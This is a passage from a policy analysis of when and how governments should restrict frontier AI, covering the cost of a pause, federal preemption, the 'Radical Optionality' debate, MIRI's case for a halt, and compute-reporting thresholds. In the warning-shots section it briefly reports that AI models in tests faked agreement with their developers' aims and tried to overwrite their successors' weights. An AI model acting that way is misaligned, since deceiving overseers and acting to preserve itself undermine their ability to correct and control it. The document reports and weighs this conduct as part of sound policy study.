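A stop also costs more when more people have invested in the expectation that AI will continue. In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that AI-related bond issues by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, would more than double during the year to over $305 billion. That is about 8 per cent of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put the companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) explains that this figure adds existing debt to obligations that don't appear on balance sheets, such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses.

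Money that a company has already spent is gone whether or not a government intervenes, so economists call it a sunk cost and leave it out of decisions about the future. These figures are therefore not the price of a restriction. The cost of a stop is the useful work that the data centres would have done, plus any damage that spreads when borrowers can't repay. The Bank is worried about that damage. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and such financing makes it hard to know who would be hurt.

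Anthropic's spending shows how quickly the cost of a pause can grow. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If Anthropic had been forced to leave all of it idle for six months while still paying for it, it would have wasted a little over $200 million at the 2023 rate and nearly $20 billion at the third-quarter 2026 rate.

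Few proposals would leave everything idle, though. A limit on new training runs would let existing data centres go on serving existing models, and most businesses that depend on those models would barely notice at first. Withdrawing a model they already use would disrupt them much sooner. Some customers deliberately guard against this by choosing open-weight models, which no provider can change or discontinue. AISI lists this as a benefit of such models, but it also puts them beyond the reach of a later restriction.

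The cost of a restriction may not keep rising. If the boom ended in a crash, developers would have spare capacity and investors would have less left to lose, so a limit on training might become cheaper, although a government might be reluctant to worsen a financial crisis. If a government says early on which conditions would trigger a limit, lenders can allow for it in their contracts, and the limit will do less damage if it comes. Such an announcement costs almost nothing compared with $4 trillion of exposure, but it helps only with deals that have not yet been signed.

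### Preemption

Delay raises the cost of a restriction gradually, but a legislature can also remove the option abruptly by passing a law. In the United States, the dispute over this is about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In June 2025 a budget bill before Congress contained a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI-specific law for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal funds. An executive order alone can't override state law, so the question went back to Congress.

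Two proposals followed in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The FRONTIER Act, from July, covers a narrower subject. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in the areas where the act sets its own rules for catastrophic risk, which are transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The summary from Trahan's office gives no end date for the bar. In November Trahan revised the approach so that the federal rules would be a minimum and stronger state laws would remain in force.

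The industry wants a single rulebook instead, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association makes the case for one in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The case has some merit even for people who care mainly about safety. Developers sell the same model in every state, and complying with fifty sets of obligations would cost money without a proportionate gain in safety. States are also weak regulators of a technology this complex. Illinois, for example, will require audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. He thinks a federal agency with power to write detailed rules could prevent this. In California, xAI meets its transparency duty with a cursory document, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Winter and Bullock agree that uniform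 federal rules are preferable in principle.

Bullock nevertheless thinks the June draft would do more harm than good as written. He objects to its breadth and timing. The draft covered laws "specifically regulating" development, and courts have often interpreted similar phrases according to what a law does in practice. In one case, the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, the draft might have overridden chatbot rules for children that companies can meet only by changing how they train a model. It would also have blocked future state laws at a time when the risks may be growing. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so Bullock fears the country would be stuck with a framework designed in 2026.

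The three-year limit weakens that fear somewhat. If Congress finds it hard to pass anything, it will also find it hard to renew an expiring ban, and the states would get their powers back by default. But three years is much longer than a lag of three to seven months. The FRONTIER Act's bar has no end date, so Congress would have to pass another law to give the states their powers back.

Whether preemption closes options on balance depends on what replaces the state powers it removes. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state powers and put almost nothing in their place. The FRONTIER Act would remove fewer and create a federal regulator, which could easily be a good exchange, since a restriction on frontier models would probably have to be federal anyway. A federal floor would keep both the state powers and the regulator, though the rules would be less uniform. Winter and Bullock argue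 that Congress should settle the federal rule on a subject before displacing state law on it, which seems sensible. A patchwork of state laws is not yet an urgent problem, because the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois are substantially the same.

### What gets cheaper with time

Waiting has advantages that the climate analogy tends to obscure, such as giving regulators time to learn what to regulate. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote for home taping and which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. A restriction on the wrong models is expensive and prevents little harm, so better targeting saves money.

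Testing tools are improving too, though unevenly. AISI can now put a model on a simulated company network and see how far it gets through a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Results like these could let a government restrict a particular ability instead of every model above a certain size. But many benchmarks may not be reliable enough for this. By late October 2026, Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight, of which it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

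A later restriction may cost the economy more but be politically easier to pass. Bullock describes administration officials who dismissed national-security risks from AI until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and who were soon discussing mandatory licences.

The concentration of computing power also makes frontier training easier to restrict. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. Few organisations can spend as much as Anthropic does, and a very large training site is hard to hide. If frontier training continues to need more computing power each year, the number of places that a limit has to reach should stay small, and a government may find it easier with time to limit the next frontier model. Keeping any fixed level of ability out of circulation, such as last year's,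 will get harder because more places can reach it over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within a year.

### Which options expire

An option expires when no later effort can bring it back. Most of the options here don't expire in this sense, though they may become harder to use with delay.

| What a government may later want to do | Effect of delay | Does the option expire? |
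|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a model, or limit who can use it | None while the developer controls it; decisive once the weights are public | Yes, separately for each model |
| Limit the next round of frontier training | More money at stake, but better tests and few sites | No |
| Put safeguards in AI chips | More chips in use without them | Only for chips already sold |
| Act through state law | Depends on what Congress passes | No, though repeal could be slow |
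| Use a competent regulator | Less chance that it is ready in time | No fixed date, but it may come too late |

The one option that clearly expires is also the hardest for a single government to preserve. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and by Raschka's measure they are about three months ahead of the American ones. If the United States had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, people could still have downloaded the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been public since 4 November. American rules on publishing weights would preserve the option only for abilities that no foreign developer had already released, and for at most a few months unless China adopted similar rules.

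## Prepare, wait or restrict now: the arguments premise by premise

A government that knows which options expire still has to decide whether to prepare, wait for more evidence or restrict AI at once. In a Harvard talk in April 2025, Winter and Bullock said most advice falls near one of two poles, "we don't know enough; do nothing" and "we know enough; regulate today". They prefer to prepare without restricting much yet.

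### The four premises

The published version of *Radical Optionality*, from April 2026, rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. Winter and Bullock define this as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to get the benefits while limiting the risks.
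3. A technology with effects that large, and with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years, so society can't wait until the technology exists.

They conclude that governments should build those institutions now and avoid heavy rules in the meantime.

Winter and Bullock don't defend the ten-year possibility, saying that others have debated it at length. In a shorter article from July, Bullock (2026) extends the period to about 15 years and says that even a small chance is enough. The earlier test for preparation gives this some support, since in several of its invented cases preparation was worthwhile when the chance of danger was 10 per cent or less. But the test counts only danger serious enough to justify a restriction, and such danger is less likely than transformative AI. If transformative AI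 has a 30 per cent chance of arriving, and a one in five chance of being that dangerous if it does, the relevant chance is 6 per cent. That is above the break-even point if a warning is certain (4.3 per cent) but below it if a warning comes only half the time (8.6 per cent).

The claim that some oversight will be needed is aimed at libertarians such as Adam Thierer, who want governments to enforce existing laws and otherwise rely on voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock reply that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely, and that AI may become as important militarily. They suspect that people who want no new rules tacitly doubt that AI will become so powerful. This is a good reply to people who would never accept oversight, but it doesn't answer those who would start regulating once the technology exists, because "some oversight" leaves the timing open. The case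 for acting now therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to build a competent regulator.

The advice to avoid heavy rules rests on a separate argument, that governments have been terrible at predicting technology. Winter and Bullock contrast America's hands-off treatment of the early Internet, which looks wise in hindsight, with its failed attempt to regulate home taping. These are only a few cases, and an endnote to the essay gives a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-destroying chemicals and reversed the damage. The history probably justifies caution about rules for risks that nobody understands yet, but it is weaker evidence for regulating late in general.

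### Does a small chance of benefit justify any sum?

The word "radical" refers to how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They want governments to commit an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to keeping options open. In another version of the text, quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter Import AI, the wording is an "extraordinary amount". In the stronger version, they argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 5 per cent chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would be worth its cost a thousand times over.

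However, "some positive effect" could be any size. Suppose a good outcome from AI is worth $10,000 trillion more than a bad one, very roughly a century of the world's present output. A $1 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of working would break even if success raised the chance of the good outcome by two in a million. To be worth a thousand times its cost, it would have to raise that chance by two in a thousand. The first billion dollars spent on testing models might well do that, but the fiftieth probably wouldn't, because the best people and the most useful tests would already be funded.

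With stakes this high, almost any measure breaks even, so breaking even is a poor guide to what to fund. Money for model testers could also go to pandemic defences or to repairing vulnerable software, and the same argument would justify those too. A government has to rank these options, which requires the effect sizes that the 5 per cent argument leaves out. Some of the resources Winter and Bullock want to use are also strictly limited. Few people can test frontier models well, and political capital is limited when Congress passes only a few dozen laws in a year.

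Misuse is a further problem, because large stakes also make the possible harms larger. Suppose a new capacity has a 5 per cent chance of doing a certain amount of good and a 1 per cent chance of helping a government do five times as much harm. Its expected value is zero even before subtracting what it costs. Winter and Bullock limit their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, and they leave out broader emergency powers because a government might abuse them. That is sensible, but it means someone must show that a measure is beneficial on balance before the argument for spending money on it applies. Clark supports all their recommendations but suspects that a motivated government could turn an authority into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined.

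None of this matters much at present budgets. Bullock points out that the UK's AI Security Institute receives ten times as much funding as its American counterpart. The case for raising the American budget to the British level requires only ordinary assumptions about costs and benefits.

### Waiting as the valuable option

Rinehart uses the same finance theory to argue for holding back. In his account, a regulator has a real option because it can act now or wait until it learns more. A new rule uses up some of that flexibility, so its immediate benefits must make up for the loss. He thinks it is often better to wait and see where problems appear, even when technology is far ahead of the law, which many people take as a reason to hurry.

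He also argues that waiting leaves a much smaller regulatory gap than people assume. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and agencies can already use consumer protection law and product recalls. He concedes that companies face legal uncertainty while regulators keep their options open, which is partly why some large firms ask for legislation. He mainly objects to hurried state laws, and would leave speculative risks to the federal government.

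Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that early rules are hard to remove. The disagreement is over whether a government can hold an authority in reserve without building it first. Rinehart treats the regulator like the owner of a natural area in Arrow and Fisher's work, who already has the right to develop it and keeps that right by doing nothing. This is accurate for some powers. An agency that can order a product recall this year can order one next year with the same staff and procedures. But the US government sees unreleased models only when developers volunteer them, and it needs people who know how to test them to understand what it sees. In such cases, a government has to build the authority before it can hold it in reserve.

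The export-control order against Fable 5 partly supports both sides. Officials found a power they could use in existing law, much as Rinehart would expect, but the power was crude. If existing law usually offers something like this, the only benefit of preparation is what a better-targeted restriction would save compared with a crude one.

Rinehart's own priorities also seem to support part of the case for preparing. He writes that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". Detecting a danger that may be present before a model's release requires information from inside the company. He could fairly answer that reporting duties are themselves rules, and that they may remain a burden after they stop being useful. An expiry date in the statute would answer much of that objection.

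Libertarians have a more basic worry, which Winter and Bullock describe, that a government given new powers may imagine problems to use them on. They answer that they recommend few powers that could do much damage, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. The first point is persuasive for testing and hiring. The second is weaker, because supervision by the White House is little help if the White House is misusing the power. Bullock admits he can't promise there will be no abuse. He expects companies to benefit anyway, because a competent government can regulate more narrowly if the public suddenly demands regulation.

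### The case that preparation is too little

Other critics think preparation does far too little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in 2024 that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It believed nothing less would prevent AI systems smarter than people from destroying humanity.

In the *Summary* of its governance research, which describes the situation as of April 2026, MIRI expects developers to soon build systems that outperform the best humans at every task, without understanding how the systems work or having a reliable way to control them. It considers human extinction the likely result, so it is much less uncertain than Winter and Bullock about the most important outcome. It also doubts that governments will get a warning before a catastrophe.

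*Radical Optionality*, like any plan to prepare, depends on a warning, although this is not among its four numbered assumptions. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that argues for an immediate halt, a useful warning would require a shocking, sudden and unexpected event that happens early enough. People would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy would have to be ready.

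A pandemic started with help from AI would be shocking enough to prompt a response, but people might not blame AI for it. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus might contain no evidence that its maker consulted a chatbot. People might also want more AI afterwards, to develop treatments and watch for the next outbreak. Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, but the public is used to them, and the obvious response is to buy AI for defence. The post concludes that there may well be no warning that produces an adequate response.

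This kind of list can make success look less likely than it is. If each of the eight conditions had a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, a single event would meet all of them about 6 per cent of the time. But there could be many events, and the post names 16 other kinds that it does not analyse. Across ten independent events, the chance that at least one would work is about 45 per cent. One of the conditions is that a policy is ready, and preparation would help to meet it. If that condition were certain to hold, the chance across ten events would rise to about 58 per cent. Both ten-event figures are probably too high, because real events are not independent and people may get used to them.

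*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the warnings have already started. In tests, AI models have faked agreement with their developers' aims and tried to overwrite the weights of their successors, and the general response was indifference. A superintelligent system, it argues, would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could learn from, so any disaster people survive would come from a weaker system, and they might draw the wrong lesson from it. The supplement also warns against using each alarm as a reason to wait for the next one.

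Some evidence since then is more encouraging. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption that there would be no meaningful warning now looks weaker, partly because AI abilities have developed unevenly. The announcement of Mythos led American officials to discuss mandatory licences, even though there had been no disaster. But the framework the president adopted in June was voluntary. That fits another claim in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, that after a crisis governments tend to adopt whatever is ready and looks easy.

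The same thing could happen to the hedge. A government that has hired testers and passed a reporting law can tell voters it has dealt with AI, and the pressure for a halt may fade. The invented figures used earlier give a rough idea of when this would matter. Suppose the danger is certain and the damage is 1,500. A halt now costs 200 and prevents all of it. A restriction after a warning costs 200 without preparation, or 80 with it, plus 3 for the preparation.

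| Chance of a usable warning | Loss if the government waits unprepared | Loss if it prepares | Loss if it halts now | Chance of a halt at which the hedge stops being worthwhile, if it rules a halt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 850 | 793 | 200 | 8.8% |
| 10% | 1,370 | 1,361 | 200 | 0.8% |

If a warning is as likely as not, the hedge is worth having even if it eliminates an 8 per cent chance of a halt. If a warning is unlikely, the hedge is not worth losing even a 1 per cent chance of a halt. People who share MIRI's view of the danger and of warnings therefore have good reason to worry about half-measures, provided that those measures do make a halt less likely.

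If a halt isn't politically feasible yet, MIRI recommends starting with an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development. It says building these could take years, so it agrees with Winter and Bullock on lead times. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes the technical means.

A halt can also be partial. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training and dangerous research while letting people keep the AI applications that are already safe. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for a 2025 report on how AI development could end in disaster, wants to slow research so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

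### How Winter and Bullock answer the case for restriction

Winter and Bullock reject the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which would ban a technology until its makers prove it safe, because it ignores the harm a ban can do. They have more respect for the argument that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit, but they reply that the benefits may be just as large, since AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that if democracies held back, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue developing AI.

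The reply about authoritarian states is strong against a restriction in one country but much weaker against an agreement that includes China, though nobody has shown that such an agreement is achievable. The reply about benefits does not account for the fact that a ten-year halt would postpone most of what AI could do for people, whereas extinction would remove it permanently. A halt would do comparable damage only if a catastrophe that AI would have prevented happened during those ten years. Winter and Bullock also rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually turned out well. This is a reasonable starting point for most inventions, but a technology that killed everyone could not appear in the historical record.

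Their last argument is that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, so people who want one should support preparation in the meantime. Bullock says that for those people, radical optionality doesn't go far enough but is still better than the status quo. The table above supports him if a halt is that unlikely. He and Winter also suggest rules that take effect automatically when a specified condition is met. Such a rule would partly answer the fear that a hedge replaces action, because a legislature would have agreed in advance to act. Someone would still have to be able to tell that the condition had been met.

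### Testing the positions by their assumptions

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a method for comparing proposals like these. The researchers took five American proposals, including SB 1047 and OpenAI's account of its own safety practices, and listed what would have to be true for each to succeed. These assumptions covered which risks matter, who should oversee them, whether the people given tasks could carry them out, and whether the proposed tools would work. All five proposals assumed that developers, users and government would share information. Four assumed that the government had enough technical talent, which the researchers doubt.

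They left out the question of when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed it. Here it is the main question, but their method still helps. They sort assumptions into factual ones, ones about capacity, ones about whether a mechanism works, and normative ones about what people ought to do. Sorted this way, the three positions look roughly like this:

| Type of assumption | Wait | Prepare | Restrict now |
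|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: how dangerous advanced AI will be | Speculative so far | Deeply uncertain | Probably catastrophic |
| Factual: whether a usable warning will come | Yes | Yes | Quite possibly not |
| Capacity: whether a government could respond well | Largely, with existing law | Only after years of building | Only after years of building |
| Mechanism: what early rules do | Stick, and often misfire | Stick, and often misfire | Prevent harm that later rules might miss |
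| Normative: what to do while the evidence is unclear | Let developers continue | Let developers continue, and get ready | Stop until it is safe |

The row on capacity is the easiest to investigate. A government could run an exercise in which officials have two weeks to assess a dangerous model and restrict it under existing law. If they succeeded, Rinehart's case would be much stronger. No exercise could settle the question in the normative row, and the question about warnings may not be answered until it is too late to act on the answer.

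Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to invest in capabilities that several proposals need. All three positions need a government that can see what developers are doing, since Rinehart wants detection, Winter and Bullock want reports to a federal agency, and MIRI wants monitoring that could enforce a worldwide halt. Narayanan and colleagues also caution that shared views can hide important differences, and the difference here is large. A few American companies could satisfy the first two demands by reporting to Washington. MIRI's demand would also require inspectors, or a technical substitute for them, in Chinese data centres.

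## Reporting of computing power and training runs

A government that wants to know what AI developers are doing can start by asking three kinds of company to report what they know. Developers know which models they are training, what they plan to train next and who holds the finished weights. Data-centre owners know where the large clusters of chips are and how much computing power those clusters have. Cloud providers know which customers rent enough computing power to train a frontier model.

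A know-your-customer duty, named after the banking rules against money laundering, requires cloud providers to check and record who their customers are. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the United States impose such a duty for advanced AI development. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version that covered the foreign customers of American cloud companies.

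Officials can also check the three reports against each other. A cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that, can do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, enough for three training runs at the Californian threshold. If nobody has reported a training run on that cluster, officials can ask the owner how the chips were used. There may be an innocent explanation, since the same chips can also serve customers.

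### How to estimate a training run

The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) processed during training. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, which brings the total to six.

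Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American laws and bills. That token count is realistic, since *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) put the figure for the leading models of early 2025 at around 15 trillion. With the same data, a model with 10¹¹ parameters would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵.

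A model's advertised size is a poor guide to whether a law covers it, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion per token would need about 5 × 10²⁴ operations for the same data, which is below both thresholds.

### The American rule that never took effect

In his executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from the developers of powerful general models and the owners of large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information about the industries that support national defence. Congress had passed no AI law that gave the department the power to collect these reports.

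The department sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed regular reporting in a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to email the department every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned one within six months. The same duty would apply to anyone who acquired a cluster with a peak above 10²⁰ operations a second, which is very roughly 100,000 advanced chips. The department would reply with questions about the security of the training process, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer.

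Trade groups mostly accepted the aim but wanted reports less often than quarterly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for one a year. CCIA (2024), a computer industry association, asked for one or two a year and 60 days to answer questions. The software association SIIA (2024) also objected to the quarterly schedule. Safety groups worried that quarterly reports would be too slow. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* and MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* recommended extra reports when something unexpected happened.

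The reporting schedule affects how much warning officials get. Suppose a company decides on a large run on 16 April, the day after a quarterly deadline. It would notify the department by 15 July and answer questions by the middle of August, four months after the decision. With two reports a year and 60 days to answer, the delay would be about eight months, and with one report a year about fourteen. A cluster just large enough to be reportable could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month at 40 per cent of its peak speed, which is shorter than any of these delays. A short notice before each large run, with a full report once a year, would probably give officials more warning than the draft rule would, and create less work for companies.

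President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department later abandoned the draft. The quarterly reporting requirement never took effect, so the department apparently collected this information only once, in the 2024 survey.

### Five companies and an email

Winter and Bullock describe the rule's burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. That is accurate for the notification but leaves out the questions that would follow. The department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. If only five companies had to report, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each, about half a full-time job.

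CCIA says that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that its members also found the estimate too low. Engineers, model testers, lawyers and sales forecasters would have to contribute. Neither group gave its own figure. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, considered the cost minimal compared with the cost of developing large models.

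If the department's estimate was ten times too low and an hour of this work costs $200, the whole industry would spend $10 million a year. That is less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every three hours in the third quarter of 2026. Winter and Bullock understate the work, but they are right that it is a small burden for companies of this size.

Leaks could easily do more harm than the paperwork. A thief who obtained the answers would learn which companies hold the most valuable weights and how they protect them, and the draft had companies send their notifications by ordinary email. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. CCIA also wanted a secure way to submit reports, a limit on how much the department collected and an explicit exemption from public-records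 requests. These requests are reasonable, and none would make the reports much less useful. The department could also inspect the most sensitive details at the company without keeping a copy.

Winter and Bullock point out that there was no objection to the basic idea from any AI company that would have had to report. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports, and stressed the need to handle them securely.

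### The legal basis

Some conservatives objected to the use of the Defense Production Act. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argues that powers under the act should be directly tied to national defence, and notes that Congress has widened the definition of that term. In its draft, the department had to explain a safety measure partly as a study of military supply, arguing, for example, that the armed forces' suppliers would need reliable models.

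The act gives broad power to gather information, but the objection has some merit. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the act among the most promising existing authorities, but says that a robust system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation.

The act has practical weaknesses too. A president could create the duty without Congress, but a successor could remove it just as quickly. The act also expires unless Congress renews it, and Lawfare gives September 2026 as the end of the most recent extension. A House committee approved a renewal bill 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The administration was still announcing funding under the act in October, as the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act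 Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) shows.

Using the Defense Production Act to require reports may also make harsher uses of the act easier. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it against Anthropic. According to Lawfare, he probably meant the act's main power to compel companies, which is far stronger than the one Biden had used for reporting. But Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not apply to AI. A statute written only for reporting would avoid this problem.

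### Registration now

The EU AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations. New York has opened registration for large frontier developers under its RAISE Act.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national register. Under the bill, a large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement each year and paying a fee. The statement would list the company's names, offices, main owners and three contacts. Failing to file would cost the developer $10,000 a day.

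The statement would not cover training runs, clusters or computing power. Officials would learn from it whom to call but very little about what the company was building, so it would replace only a small part of the abandoned rule. Other parts of the bill would add reports on safety incidents and on the risks of models that developers use internally.

### Which restrictions would become cheaper

*AI Models and Computing Clusters Reporting* (2024), by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, noted that the Commerce Department's rule would restrict nothing by itself but could lead to further regulation. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, by another law firm, Winston & Strawn, described the reports as advance notice of activities that the government might want to keep from China. An option-preserving measure should work this way, but each report helps with only some restrictions.

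| Report | Restriction it would make cheaper | Where it would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Delaying or limiting the next frontier models | Models that already exist |
| Location and size of clusters | Stopping work at a particular site | Smuggled chips and many small sites |
| Large cloud customers | Cutting off one customer without closing the data centre | Developers with their own data centres |
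| Who holds a model's weights, and how securely | Withdrawing a model or requiring better security | Weights that anyone can download |
| Names, owners and contacts | Delivering an order quickly | Deciding which model or site the order should cover |

A register would have helped officials little with the order against Fable 5, because they already knew which company ran the model and how to reach it. Reports would matter more for a limit on training, because outsiders cannot easily see a run in progress. But reports depend on honesty, and a company that intends to break a later limit has a reason to hide its run from the start. Location checks on chips could catch some of what such a company leaves out.

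### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and an American threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it. Computing power is also growing, so more companies will train ordinary models above that threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models while covering too many harmless ones.

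Developers can also spend computation after training, when people use the model. The model can try a problem many times and choose the best answer, or reason at length before it replies. Ansari suggests that a model working this way may need only 10²⁴ training operations to gain an ability that would need 10²⁶ in a model that answers in one pass. None of the threshold rules Ansari compares counts this extra computation. Cluster reports would still reveal some of it, because serving many users this way takes a lot of chips. Know-your-customer checks are harder to apply here, since a provider would have to examine huge numbers of small requests instead of a few long rentals.

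Developers could avoid reporting a cluster by distributing training across several sites. The Commerce Department's draft counted machines as one cluster only if connections faster than 300 gigabits a second linked them. A developer could spread a run over ten sites with 20,000 chips each and slower links between them. Together the sites would have twice the computing power that triggers reporting, but no single site would have enough to be reportable. The developer would still have to report the training run itself, so the gap matters mainly when the developer is dishonest.

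A reporting rule must also specify which operations count toward its threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. If training the teacher took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and training the new model took 2 × 10²⁵, only their total would exceed 10²⁶. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count the teacher's operations, and notes that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would not. The paper also notes that DeepSeek's widely quoted $6 million figure leaves out the cost of a stronger model whose outputs it used. The low figure therefore reflects an accounting choice as well as real efficiency.

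Casper and colleagues would also count computing power used for discarded attempts and for producing training data, but exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that companies don't cut safety work to stay under a limit. They want itemised reports that an auditor can check, which would take more work than an email. Without such reports, two companies could do the same training and report very different totals.

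### Ways to repair the threshold

Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the threshold, and Casper and colleagues suggest a review every three or six months. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, and would require a review only once every two years. The ban on lowering it protects small companies from a regulator that keeps extending its reach, but does nothing about dangerous models that need less computation. Letting the agency also lower the threshold, within limits set by Congress, would handle both problems better.

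A threshold based on money is harder to avoid through efficiency, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train will often spend the savings on more training. Casper and colleagues recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, either of which would be enough. With a single limit, a developer could stay under it by choosing between human-written training data, which is expensive but uses almost no computation, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but uses a lot.

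The FRONTIER Act instead counts a developer as large only if it meets three tests. It must have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, and over the previous three years it must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that spent several billion dollars on a model for its own use and sold nothing would not have to register. A revenue test is a sensible way to spare small companies, but the spending test already does that, and the revenue test exempts a developer that officials would very much want to know about.

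Capability thresholds would not need a proxy, but they are poorly suited to advance notice because nobody can test a model before it exists. Someone also has to decide which models to test. Caputo expects the European compute threshold to matter more than its wording suggests because it gives the regulator a workable list of models to choose from. Capability tests make more sense for deciding which of the reported models need stricter rules.

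A reporting threshold does not need to be very accurate, and can be set well below any threshold for restriction, because reporting a harmless model takes little work. If a threshold of 10²⁵ operations applied to fifty companies, and each spent the 333 hours that the Commerce Department expected, the total would be about 17,000 hours a year, or a little more than eight full-time jobs.

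## Tracking where advanced AI chips are

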